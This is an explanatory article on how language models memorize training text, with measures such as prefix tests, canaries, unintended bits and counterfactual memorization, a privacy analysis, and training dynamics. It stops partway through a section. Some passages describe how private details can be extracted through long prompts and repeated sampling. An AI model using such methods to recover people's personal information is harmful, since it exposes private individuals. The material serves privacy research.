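# Intended and Unintended Memorization in Language Models, and the Limits of Curating Training Data

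## What is memorization in a language model?

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a large body of text, called a corpus, much of which usually comes from the web. Memorization means that the trained model holds information about particular passages of the corpus, whether or not it ever outputs them. Some of what a model memorizes is useful, such as the wording of a law, but it may also memorize private information, such as a person's phone number.

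Suppose that a corpus contains both of these sentences:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Elena Marsh's phone number is 555-0142.

The first states a public fact. Elena Marsh is an invented person who represents anyone whose number once appeared on a web page, for example in a notice to members of a local choir. Her number is personal information, meaning information about an identifiable person. It is also a private detail, because a model that disclosed it to strangers would violate the expectations under which she shared it.

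### Training and generation

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a trained model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*).

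Training produces those probabilities. The training program works through the corpus, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The shift favours "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" and "555" after "Elena Marsh's phone number is". The first and largest run, on general text, is called pretraining. Developers often follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific set of texts, such as medical notes or customer emails. Either stage can leave memorized text in the weights.

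To write, the program picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The rule for picking is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives, in principle, the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the output varies. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal when measuring memorization.

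Nobody can look up Elena Marsh's number in a model's weights as they could in a database, even if the model has memorized it. Lemley and Cooper stress that companies are not hiding where such information is stored. Even the people who build models generally do not know which pieces of information the weights retain, or where.

### Memorization, extraction and repetition

People often use "memorization" to mean several things at once. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for lawyers, distinguishes memorization from extraction and regurgitation. In the essay's terms, a model has memorized a training text if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that text. Extraction occurs when a user intentionally gets the model to output such a copy, and regurgitation occurs when the model outputs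 one, whatever the user intended. Requiring a substantial portion suits copyright. For privacy, the broader sense of memorization, which covers any information about a particular passage, fits better because revealing just seven digits can cause serious harm.

The model has memorized Elena Marsh's phone number by the time training ends, even if nobody ever asks for it. A stalker who types "Elena Marsh's phone number is" and gets the right digits has extracted it. If a user asks for a sample business letter and her number appears in the letterhead, the model has repeated it without anyone seeking it.

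When a language model has memorized a passage, one continuation is far more probable than the others, though the others remain possible. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95 percent of the time. When they prompted Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and used greedy decoding, it continued with the text of the first Harry Potter novel.

Courts have begun to consider whether a model's weights contain copies of memorized works. If they do, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if no prompt ever reproduces the work. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The same reasoning applies to private details. A developer who publishes the weights distributes whatever they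 contain and cannot filter what other people later extract.

Language models sometimes repeat training text even when no one is trying to extract it, but how often they do so depends heavily on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three open models whose entire training corpora are public, so that they could search the corpus for every output. Fewer than 1 percent of outputs contained 50 or more consecutive tokens of training text when the prompts were everyday sentences. The share rose to between 9 and 14 percent when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9 percent for one model to 41.4 percent for another.

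Most of the long runs that appeared without a prompt were duplicated boilerplate (software licences, code and page templates). That is some comfort to Elena Marsh, but in one of the models, 6.6 percent of unprompted outputs contained a long run that occurs only once in the corpus. All three models were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and Barmina and colleagues warn against assuming the figures apply to chatbots without testing.

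### The prefix test

Researchers can't read a model's weights, so they study memorization through its outputs. They usually use the prefix test, in which they give the model the start of a passage from the corpus and check whether it continues with the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) count a string as extractable if the model, under greedy decoding, produces it exactly when given the words that preceded it in training. In their example, the prefix is "My phone number is" and the continuation is "555-6789". In their experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, or about 25 words, without an error.

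Some researchers also give credit for partial matches, but these scores need careful interpretation. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues score a continuation by the share of its tokens that are correct. In one of their made-up examples, the true text says that patient Jane Doe lives in the United States, and the model writes that John Doe lives in the United Kingdom. The continuation scores 0.7 even though it gets the first name, pronoun and country wrong, and these are most of the important information about the patient.

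A failed prefix test is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text, partly because the prefix may be too short. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the same model with 6 billion weights completed 33 percent of the test passages when given 50 tokens and 65 percent when given 450. The shorter prompts therefore missed about half of the passages that the longer ones extracted. The test set deliberately over-represented text that recurs in the corpus, so the percentages are a poor estimate for the corpus as a whole, but the comparison holds. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) adds that results with a 32-token prefix also depend on the text before it in the prompt, and that this dependence shrinks at 64 and 128 tokens. A tester who tries only "Elena Marsh's phone number is" may therefore get nothing from a model that would supply the number if prompted with the choir's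 whole notice.

Another reason is that the standard test allows only one attempt. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) trace one failure token by token. For the first 36 tokens of the continuation, the correct token was also the most probable one. At the next position it ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the output diverged from the passage, which the test recorded as a failure. But when the model sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage per attempt, so a user would need about six attempts. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, a single greedy attempt extracted 1.3 percent of passages from a mid-sized Pythia model. Allowing many attempts raised the figure to as much as 9.04 percent. Someone looking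 for a phone number can make repeated attempts because they can check each result by dialling it.

A model can memorize text that users will never see in its output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a training passage with the probability it assigns to similar text it never trained on. For passages from books, the threshold separating the two can be as low as one in a billion billion billion. A passage above the threshold is more probable than general skill with language would explain, which is evidence of memorization even if nobody could draw enough samples to see the passage appear. In a commercial product, filters may also block text that the model would readily produce.

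A model can also reproduce text it hasn't memorized, mainly when the text is short. On Wikipedia articles, Cooper and colleagues found that one open model reproduced unseen 10-token continuations about 24 percent as often as ones from its training data, because some prose is predictable. Barmina and colleagues report that in the same work, these false matches almost vanished with 50-token continuations. A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, but a match can still be evidence of memorization because the digits are arbitrary, and general skill with English does not make 555-0142 more likely than 555-0143.

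### Canaries and the 2019 study

An earlier line of work had already made use of that arbitrariness. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, which they presented at a security conference in 2019, planted invented strings in training data and then checked whether the model had memorized them. They called the strings canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn of gas. A random number is useless for predicting financial news, so any trace of it in the weights is unintended memorization in the everyday sense, a detail that no developer asked for. (The phrase has since acquired a formal definition as well.)

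Researchers added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on the result. The model was tiny by present standards, with about 600,000 weights, and much too small to store the collection word for word. Given the sentence up to "078-", it filled in the remaining digits.

In a companion experiment, the canary was "the random number is 281265017". Carlini (2019), in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, a summary for general readers, notes that the model completed the number when given its first four digits but not when given only the words. But when the researchers ranked all possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them, the canary's number came first. A naive prefix test would have missed this text, which the model had plainly memorized.

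Carlini and colleagues used this ranking to define a measure they called exposure, which is higher the closer the canary is to the top. They used it to track memorization during training. After one pass over the data, the canary was already eight times as probable as another random number in the same format. After three passes, someone guessing in the order of the model's ranking would have needed less than a hundredth of the guesses required without the model.

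The model memorized the canary while it was still getting better at its task, which counts against the obvious explanation, overfitting. A model overfits when it trains for so long that it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. In a run on a small sample of the data, the model's error on unseen text reached its lowest point at the tenth pass and then rose. Exposure peaked at the same pass and then declined. Carlini and colleagues wrote, "None of our results are due to overtraining", and stopping the training early did not solve the problem.

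One pass is not always enough. They ran the same test on Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion feature for email, which was trained on a vastly larger corpus, and found no measurable memorization of canaries that made up about one sequence in a billion. The models of 2019 also had a different design from today's. Still, later research agrees on the main point. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that larger language models memorize more and do so sooner in training, which conventional overfitting does not fully explain. Researchers still use canaries, including to test fine-tuning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) keeps the exposure measure but reports separately whether the model outputs the secret, since a code can rank first and still not appear in the output.

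### Memorization that developers want

Preventing all memorization would make a language model much less useful. Without a search engine, a model can answer where Marie Curie was born only from its weights. The wording of such a fact hardly matters, and many pages repeat it, so the model doesn't need to memorize any particular page. But developers want the model to reproduce quotations and statutes word for word, because even a small error misquotes the source or can change the law's meaning, as when "may" replaces "shall".

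Biderman and colleagues, several of whom built the Pythia models, object on these grounds to research that aims only to reduce the total amount of memorized text. In their view "only some memorization is bad", and models should memorize facts so that they do not give users plausible inventions instead. They also point out that much of the existing work lowers memorization on average, so a specific passage, such as one containing Elena Marsh's number, may still be memorized.

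The developer therefore needs the model to memorize some details and not others. After "Marie Curie was born in", the model should continue with "Warsaw". After "Elena Marsh's phone number is", it should rate 555-0142 no more probable than any other number. But training scores the model the same way on both sentences, by the probability it gives to each next token.

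## Which memorization is intended?

Training treats Marie Curie's birthplace and Elena Marsh's phone number alike, so deciding which one a model is meant to memorize requires a standard from outside training. Machine-learning researchers have proposed standards computed from the probabilities a model gives to a text. Privacy scholars look at how people originally shared the information. Both approaches separate the birthplace from the phone number, but they classify many other texts differently.

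### Counting bits against a reference model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition of unintended memorization, which is based on a link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the shorter the code a computer can use to store it with the model's help. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible code, but a standard compression method can store a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the text. The result of a coin toss takes one bit, and a text with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

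If a model has stored something about a text, the text costs fewer bits with the model than without it. Some of that saving may come from general skill, however. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic predicts those digits whether or not it has ever trained on them. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for the process that produces such text in general:

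unintended memorization of a text = its cost under the reference model − its cost under whichever of the two models predicts it better

Suppose a record takes 40 bits to encode under the reference model and 5 bits under the trained model. The trained model then holds 35 bits of unintended memorization about it. The reference model assigns the record a probability of about one in a trillion, and the trained model one in 32. If the record took 50 bits under the trained model, unintended memorization would be zero rather than minus ten, because the formula uses the shorter of the two encodings. Intended memorization, in this formal sense, is the rest of what the model holds about the record. If the record takes 100 bits with no model, the 5-bit encoding saves 95 bits, of which 35 are unintended memorization and 60 are intended.

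The definition separates the two example sentences well. A reference model with broad general knowledge might give "Warsaw" a probability of 90 percent and the trained model 95 percent, a difference of less than a tenth of a bit. Elena Marsh's number has seven random digits, which take about 23 bits to encode under a reference model whose training data didn't mention her. If the trained model gives her number a probability of one half, encoding it takes one bit, and the other 22 bits are unintended memorization.

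Measuring memorization in bits also detects partial leaks, which a prefix test counts as failures. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted secret numbers in the training records for an adapter, a small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to a model while the model's own weights stay fixed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the adapter held 92 percent of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60 percent of the bits of eight-digit ones. If the 60 percent applied equally to each secret, the odds of guessing an eight-digit secret would be about one in 1,600 instead of one in 100 million.

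The weak point is the reference model. Nobody knows the true process behind natural text, so another language model has to stand in for it. In their text experiments, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the tested model's training data. If that collection contains the choir's notice, the reference model may have memorized Elena Marsh's number too. If it has, the 22 bits shrink towards zero, even though the trained model is as likely as before to produce her number.

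### How much can a model hold?

Morris and colleagues avoided the problem of the reference by training on random strings. Each string consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so it carried exactly 704 bits. The strings contained no pattern to learn, so a model could help compress a string only by memorizing it. The team trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights) on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount each model memorized rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on how much a model can memorize, since training does not necessarily find the best possible weights.

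The figure evidently depends on the model and the task. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter, while their adapters held between 2.0 and 3.4. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, and the lower end comes from experiments on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on models that had to memorize random labels instead of strings, and got only 0.78 bits.

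Researchers also dispute whether the amount a model can memorize is best described as a fixed number of bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments trained models too briefly and with too little tuning. They trained very small models for up to 40,000 passes over as many as 49,920 invented facts. The number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. But their parameter count excludes the table that holds one such list for every token, and this table grows with the number of facts, so the result does not directly imply that a whole model can store more bits per parameter.

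Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At a working figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, whereas the text takes up some 7 terabytes. Spread evenly over the corpus, that capacity is about 0.002 bits per token. A notice of 100 tokens would get about a fifth of a bit, far too little to store a phone number.

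A low average does not protect any one person, however, because a model need not spread its capacity evenly. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so 29 billion bits could hold about 870 million of them. A real model also has to store grammar, facts and everything else it uses, and the capacity estimate comes from models no more than 1/400 of this size. But even at 0.78 bits per parameter, there would be room for about 190 million numbers. Elena Marsh's seven digits would take up less than a billionth of the 29 billion bits.

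This affects how to interpret the more reassuring results from Morris and colleagues. They tested membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in the training set. They predict that the standard method fails on the average text for most modern models, because the training corpora are so large relative to the models' capacity. They also found that models trained on enough text completed passages from it about as often as passages they had never trained on. Both results concern typical texts, and the second comes from a corpus carefully cleared of repeated copies. A model consistent with both results could still have memorized a small number of passages thoroughly, such as the once-only passages that Barmina and colleagues found in unprompted output.

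### Leaving a text out of training

A more direct way to find out what a model learned from one text is to retrain it without that text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines counterfactual memorization as models' accuracy at predicting a text, token by token, when it was in their training set, minus the accuracy of models trained without it. A score near zero means that models predict the text about equally well without having trained on it.

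Comparing only two models is unreliable because chance affects every training run, and training a new pair for every text would take far too much computation. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models on each of three collections, giving every model a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training set of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document.

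Odd-looking text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables and pages that mixed languages. A recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles scored 0.58, meaning that models trained on it predicted 58 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that were not. News reports of specific events came next. Stock-market notices written from a template scored below 0.04. Among documents with near-copies in the collection, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they designed the measure to leave out common knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France".

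Marie Curie's birthplace would have a counterfactual memorization score close to zero, since removing one page about her leaves thousands of others. But without the choir's notice, the model could only guess Elena Marsh's number. Morris and colleagues regard counterfactual memorization as a special case of their definition, in which the reference is another model of the same family. In this example, the reference model was not trained on the notice, so it cannot have memorized the number from it.

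The counterfactual measure can give sharply different results from tests that only check whether a model reproduces a text. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on an artificial language and followed three strings that differed in frequency. Judged by reproduction, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes over the data, and the least frequent one last, after 12. The counterfactual measure reversed the order. A frequent string shares its patterns with many others, so the model can predict it fairly well without training on it.

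Retraining the largest models is infeasible, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which one model was trained on a standard corpus and the other on a corpus with test passages inserted. Anyone can compare the two without further training, but only on the inserted passages. The method in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) requires only the finished model and a sample of its training text. It divides the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after 5,000 random openings. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also fairly likely after other openings, so the ratio is low.

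In a trial on 50 phrases, the ratio correlated reasonably well with counterfactual memorization (0.71). Tiwari and colleagues then applied it to larger models and concluded that 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that earlier tests would have labelled memorized were simply common. Elena Marsh's number would not count as common, because hardly any other opening leads to those digits. The number a plumber prints in every advertisement would not count as common either, because it is just as arbitrary, but the plumber wants people to find it.

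### The setting in which people share information

The difference between Elena Marsh and the plumber lies in what each of them expected to happen to the number. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, made such expectations the basis of a theory of privacy. Nissenbaum, an information scientist, was writing about surveillance in public places, where the usual division into public and private information gives poor answers. Contextual integrity, as the theory is known, judges the movement of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. (The "contextual memorization" that Ghosh and colleagues propose is a stricter version of the counterfactual measure and has no connection with it.)

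Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five details needed to describe a movement of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition for passing it on, such as confidentiality or the person's consent. Sharing information does not in itself violate privacy. A patient gives up no privacy by describing symptoms to a doctor, but the doctor violates the patient's privacy by repeating them to the patient's employer.

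The choir's secretary gave Elena Marsh's phone number to the other members so that they could arrange rehearsals. When a chatbot gives it to a stranger, the information is about the same person and of the same type, but the sender, the recipient and the purpose have changed. A chatbot that tells the stranger where Marie Curie was born violates nobody's expectations, because biographers published that fact for anyone to read.

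The number in the choir's notice was already public on the open web, but making public information easier to find can still change who sees it. Nissenbaum makes this point in reply to people who defended putting court records online on the grounds that anyone could always have read the paper files. A file that someone must visit a courthouse to read reaches different people, under different conditions, from one that anybody can search from home. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to training data. A programmer who posts an address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub does so for a particular purpose. Other details are online only because someone published them to harm the person concerned.

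One difficulty with the theory, which Nissenbaum acknowledges, is that existing norms may simply suit whoever had the power to establish them. Another is that many new uses of data, arguably including training language models on the web, have no earlier practice to compare them with. Nissenbaum answers that a breach of existing norms creates a presumption against a practice but does not settle the matter. One then has to weigh the interests of the people affected, wider political values and the purposes of the setting. For instance, passing medical data to public health officials to contain an infection may be justified even against a patient's wishes. A committee could sensibly follow this procedure, but it does not produce a score.

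Researchers who want a score tend to leave out most of the theory of contextual integrity. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine studies that apply the theory to language models and judged that eight replaced its idea of privacy with something narrower, such as a list of sensitive data types, a rule to share as little as possible, or compliance with a statute. They argue that the law is a poor substitute for norms because photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

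### Where the standards disagree

The standards conflict on facts that are rare but public and on private details that have spread. The entries in the table below apply to information that the model has learned and can reproduce.

| Text in the corpus | Unintended bits | Counterfactual memorization | Private detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie's birthplace, on thousands of pages | Almost none | Almost none | No |
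| Elena Marsh's number, on one page | Many | High | Yes |
| A by-law of a small town, on one page | Many | High | No |
| A leaked phone number, on 200 pages | Few, if the reference model trained on the copies | Almost none | Yes |

Most developers would be glad to have the by-law in the model, and its exact wording matters as much as that of any national statute. Memorizing it is intended in the everyday sense, but most of that memorization is unintended in the formal sense, because general knowledge of by-laws does not supply this one's fees and dates. A developer who tried to minimize unintended bits would be trying to reduce the model's rare knowledge of this kind, and some theorists argue that models cannot predict well without memorizing rare examples.

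The leaked number is the more troubling case. Suppose that 200 websites have copied it. In an experiment like that of Zhang and colleagues, models trained without one particular copy would still have trained on about 50 others, and would predict the number nearly as well. The score would be close to zero, as it is for common knowledge. Leaving out all 200 copies together would expose the leak, but leaving out every page that mentions Marie Curie's birthplace would make "Warsaw" look memorized too. Someone has to decide which pages to remove together, and the measure doesn't determine that choice.

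Brown and colleagues argue that a secret does not become public knowledge once a particular number of people know it, so appearing on 200 websites does not by itself make a number public. A company's credit card number can stay secret even when hundreds of employees have it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published anything. The subject would have come up repeatedly in their emails, and a model trained on those emails could have exposed their sources.

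Contextual integrity gives the right answer in all four rows, but only to someone who already knows where the information came from. Brown and colleagues stress that people make these judgments using knowledge that is not in the text, such as who is speaking to whom and what they have said before. People also memorize many secrets and keep them by judging when to speak. A training program has only the text. If Elena Marsh were a plumber advertising for customers, she would be pleased if a chatbot passed on her number, but the corpus might contain the same sentence about her, token for token, with the same bit count and counterfactual score.

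## Why does training store private details and public facts alike?

A short calculation shows why training treats Marie Curie's birthplace and Elena Marsh's phone number alike. The finished model usually stores them very differently, but that difference comes from how often, when and in what words they appear in the corpus.

### The loss and its gradient

At each position in a text, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

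pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The probabilities always add up to one, so raising one token's score lowers the probability of all the others.

Programmers call the token that actually comes next the correct token, but "correct" only means that the text contains it. From its probability, the training program calculates a number called the loss:

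loss = −ln p(correct token)

This is the code length from the previous section in different units. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

To reduce the loss, the program needs to know how it responds to a small change in each score. These rates of change are called the gradient. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives −z(correct) + ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)). The first part contributes −1 to the gradient for the correct token and nothing for the others. The second part contributes pᵢ for every token. The gradient is therefore

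- p − 1 for the correct token
- p for every other token.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score as the difference between the probability the model assigned to that token and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the correct token's score up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, and pushes every other token's score down by that token's own probability.

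Suppose that at some point in training, the model gives a probability of 0.01 both to "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" and to "555" after "Elena Marsh's phone number is". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Curie sentence | Marsh sentence | Probability | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw (correct) | 555 (correct) | 0.01 | +0.99 |
| Paris | 020 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| All other tokens together | All other tokens together | 0.69 | −0.69 |

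No term in the formula depends on whether the sentence is true, whether it was public, or whom it could harm. If the web page had wrongly said Curie was born in Vienna, training would have raised the probability of "Vienna".

The push shrinks as the model improves. After training on many pages about Curie, the model may give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95, and the next such page pushes it up by only 0.05. Elena Marsh's number still gets close to the full push, because nothing else in the corpus helps predict it. Training pushes hardest on whatever the model predicts worst, which includes most private details.

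Replacing the loss with a similar function would not make training distinguish private details from public facts. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning, analyses a family of losses that depend on the probability of the correct token and never increase as that probability increases. A developer could choose one that gives very improbable tokens less influence on the model. That would reduce the influence of Elena Marsh's number, but also of the fees in a small town's by-law, which are just as hard to guess.

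Equal pushes on the scores can produce unequal changes in the weights. The program works backwards from the scores through the whole model, and which weights change most depends on the preceding text. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the model's last layer distorts the signal, because it represents each position with far fewer numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Two sentences with identical pushes may therefore be stored with different strength. But the distortion comes from the shape of the network, so there is no reason to expect it to favour public facts over private details.

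### How repeated pushes add up

A single update of the model's weights, calculated from a batch of texts, usually changes the model very little, and later training partly undoes the change. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) showed this by measuring models after every such update, or training step. The researchers resumed the training of partly trained models from the open OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and added passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps.

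Each time a passage appeared, the model's probability for its key phrases jumped, then fell as the model trained on other text. When the passage reappeared soon enough, the new gain added to what remained of the earlier one. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", meaning that if a fact recurs so rarely that the model loses each gain before the next, no amount of training will teach it. They estimated the threshold by extending their forgetting curves, so its exact value is uncertain. The larger model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one, but models further along in training did not gain more than those at earlier stages.

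More recently, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real documents in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens, but replaced a small part of the data with one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair were matched by source, length and difficulty. They compared their run with the one published by the model's developers, which used the original data in the same order.

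One appearance in the training data made a document's tokens about 2 percent more probable on average. In 85 percent of pairs, the included document gained more than its partner. For scientific papers that appeared up to 32 times, the gain in log probability was almost exactly proportional to the number of appearances, rising from 0.023 per token after one appearance to 0.726 after 32.

Because these are logarithms, each further copy multiplies the probability. If a 50-token passage gains the average amount, one appearance would make the whole passage about three times as probable, and 32 appearances would make it nearly six quadrillion times as probable. This may explain why models reproduce repeated text far more often than the number of copies alone would suggest, a pattern that Xiong and colleagues report from earlier research.

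Banaei and colleagues also tracked how much of each gain survived. Documents that appeared in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21 percent of their peak gain, whereas those that appeared after update 20,000 kept up to 82 percent. But the early documents' peak gains were about four times as high, because the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, fell steadily to zero during this stage. The two differences nearly cancelled out, so a document's timing made little difference to its effect on the finished model. The later training that turns the model into a chatbot removed only about a tenth of the average effect.

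### Why some rare text survives

Some rare text does not fade from a model during training, so even a single web page may give Elena Marsh reason to worry. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Using the Pythia models, they compared memorized sequences that appear more than five times in the corpus, memorized sequences that appear up to five times, and similar sequences that the models had not memorized. At saved points in training, they simulated an update and measured whether each part of it helped or hurt the model's prediction of a given sequence.

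For the frequent sequences, training on other text tended to weaken what the model had memorized, so restoring it took repeated copies. For the rare ones, the other updates were neutral on average, so the model could keep a sequence without seeing it again. The study used only 32 sequences of each type and simulated the updates, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common such cases are. But it suggests that a developer cannot assume a detail will fade just because it is rare.

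Still, models seem to rarely memorize a long passage verbatim after seeing it once. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained Pythia models on a new passage once and tested them every ten steps. At its best, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens in a row, even with batches much smaller than those of normal pretraining.

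Huang and colleagues also looked at rare sequences that the same model appeared to have memorized. More than half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and about a fifth were variants of other text that an exact search had missed. Similar explanations may account for some of the passages that Barmina and colleagues found in unprompted output and that appeared only once in the training data. But even when Huang and colleagues shuffled a passage's tokens into a meaningless order, the models reproduced about five in a row after one appearance. Seven digits can take up fewer than five tokens, so these explanations are less reassuring about phone numbers than about paragraphs.

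Predictability also mattered in the repeated training. The models generally memorized longer stretches of ordinary prose than of shuffled text, and versions from later in training memorized more of both. A model that already predicts most of a sentence has less left to memorize. The sentence containing Elena Marsh's number is ordinary English except for the number itself, which has no pattern.

### Different wordings and other people's facts

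A model may reproduce a sentence perfectly and still be unable to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half. When each person had one biography, the models could complete the biography's sentences but mostly failed to answer the questions. In another 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*, accuracy was 9.7 percent with one biography per person and 96.6 percent with five that differed in wording and sentence order.

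Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal calculations and found that a model attached facts to a person's name when the training text worded them in varied ways, but to the surrounding text when it saw only one wording. This may be another reason why prompting with the choir's whole notice could produce Elena Marsh's number when prompting with her name alone does not.

Chang and colleagues saw a related difference during training. Exact copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases did, but the gains faded faster, and both reached similar levels by the end of the measurements.

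Facts about famous people also help models store facts about obscure ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of their invented people varied biographies, the models became better at answering questions about the rest too. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The models in that study first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common. Progress then stalled while they developed the internal connections needed to look up a fact by a person's name, and they learned facts about individuals only afterwards. The stall was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Thousands of pages about people like Marie Curie may therefore help a model develop the connections it uses to store Elena Marsh's number. These experiments used small models and invented biographies, so the effect may be weaker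 in a large model trained on the web.

Related text can also raise the probability of a document that the model has never trained on. Banaei and colleagues left some scientific papers out of training, and those papers still gained 0.042 per token from training on other papers, nearly twice as much as a paper gained from appearing once in the training data. But no amount of text about other people reveals the digits of Elena Marsh's number, so the model can learn them only from copies of the number.

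Facts also compete for space in the weights. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures. Adding a label similar to a website's name before every useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

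A model can thus learn to treat sources differently if the text identifies them. But the label in this experiment marked text that was worth learning for better predictions, and such text may not be fit to share. A model may learn to favour a website that publishes people's home addresses in the same way, if the pages name the site and recur often enough.

### The Hubble experiments

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues varied most of these factors within one set of models. They trained the pairs of 1- and 8-billion-parameter models described earlier, with and without test passages, on both 100 and 500 billion tokens of web text. The passages included book extracts, biographies, chats and exam questions. The team randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these levels for the smaller sets of passages. The additions made up 0.08 percent of the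 smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one. The team also removed web pages that matched the longer passages, to keep the counts accurate.

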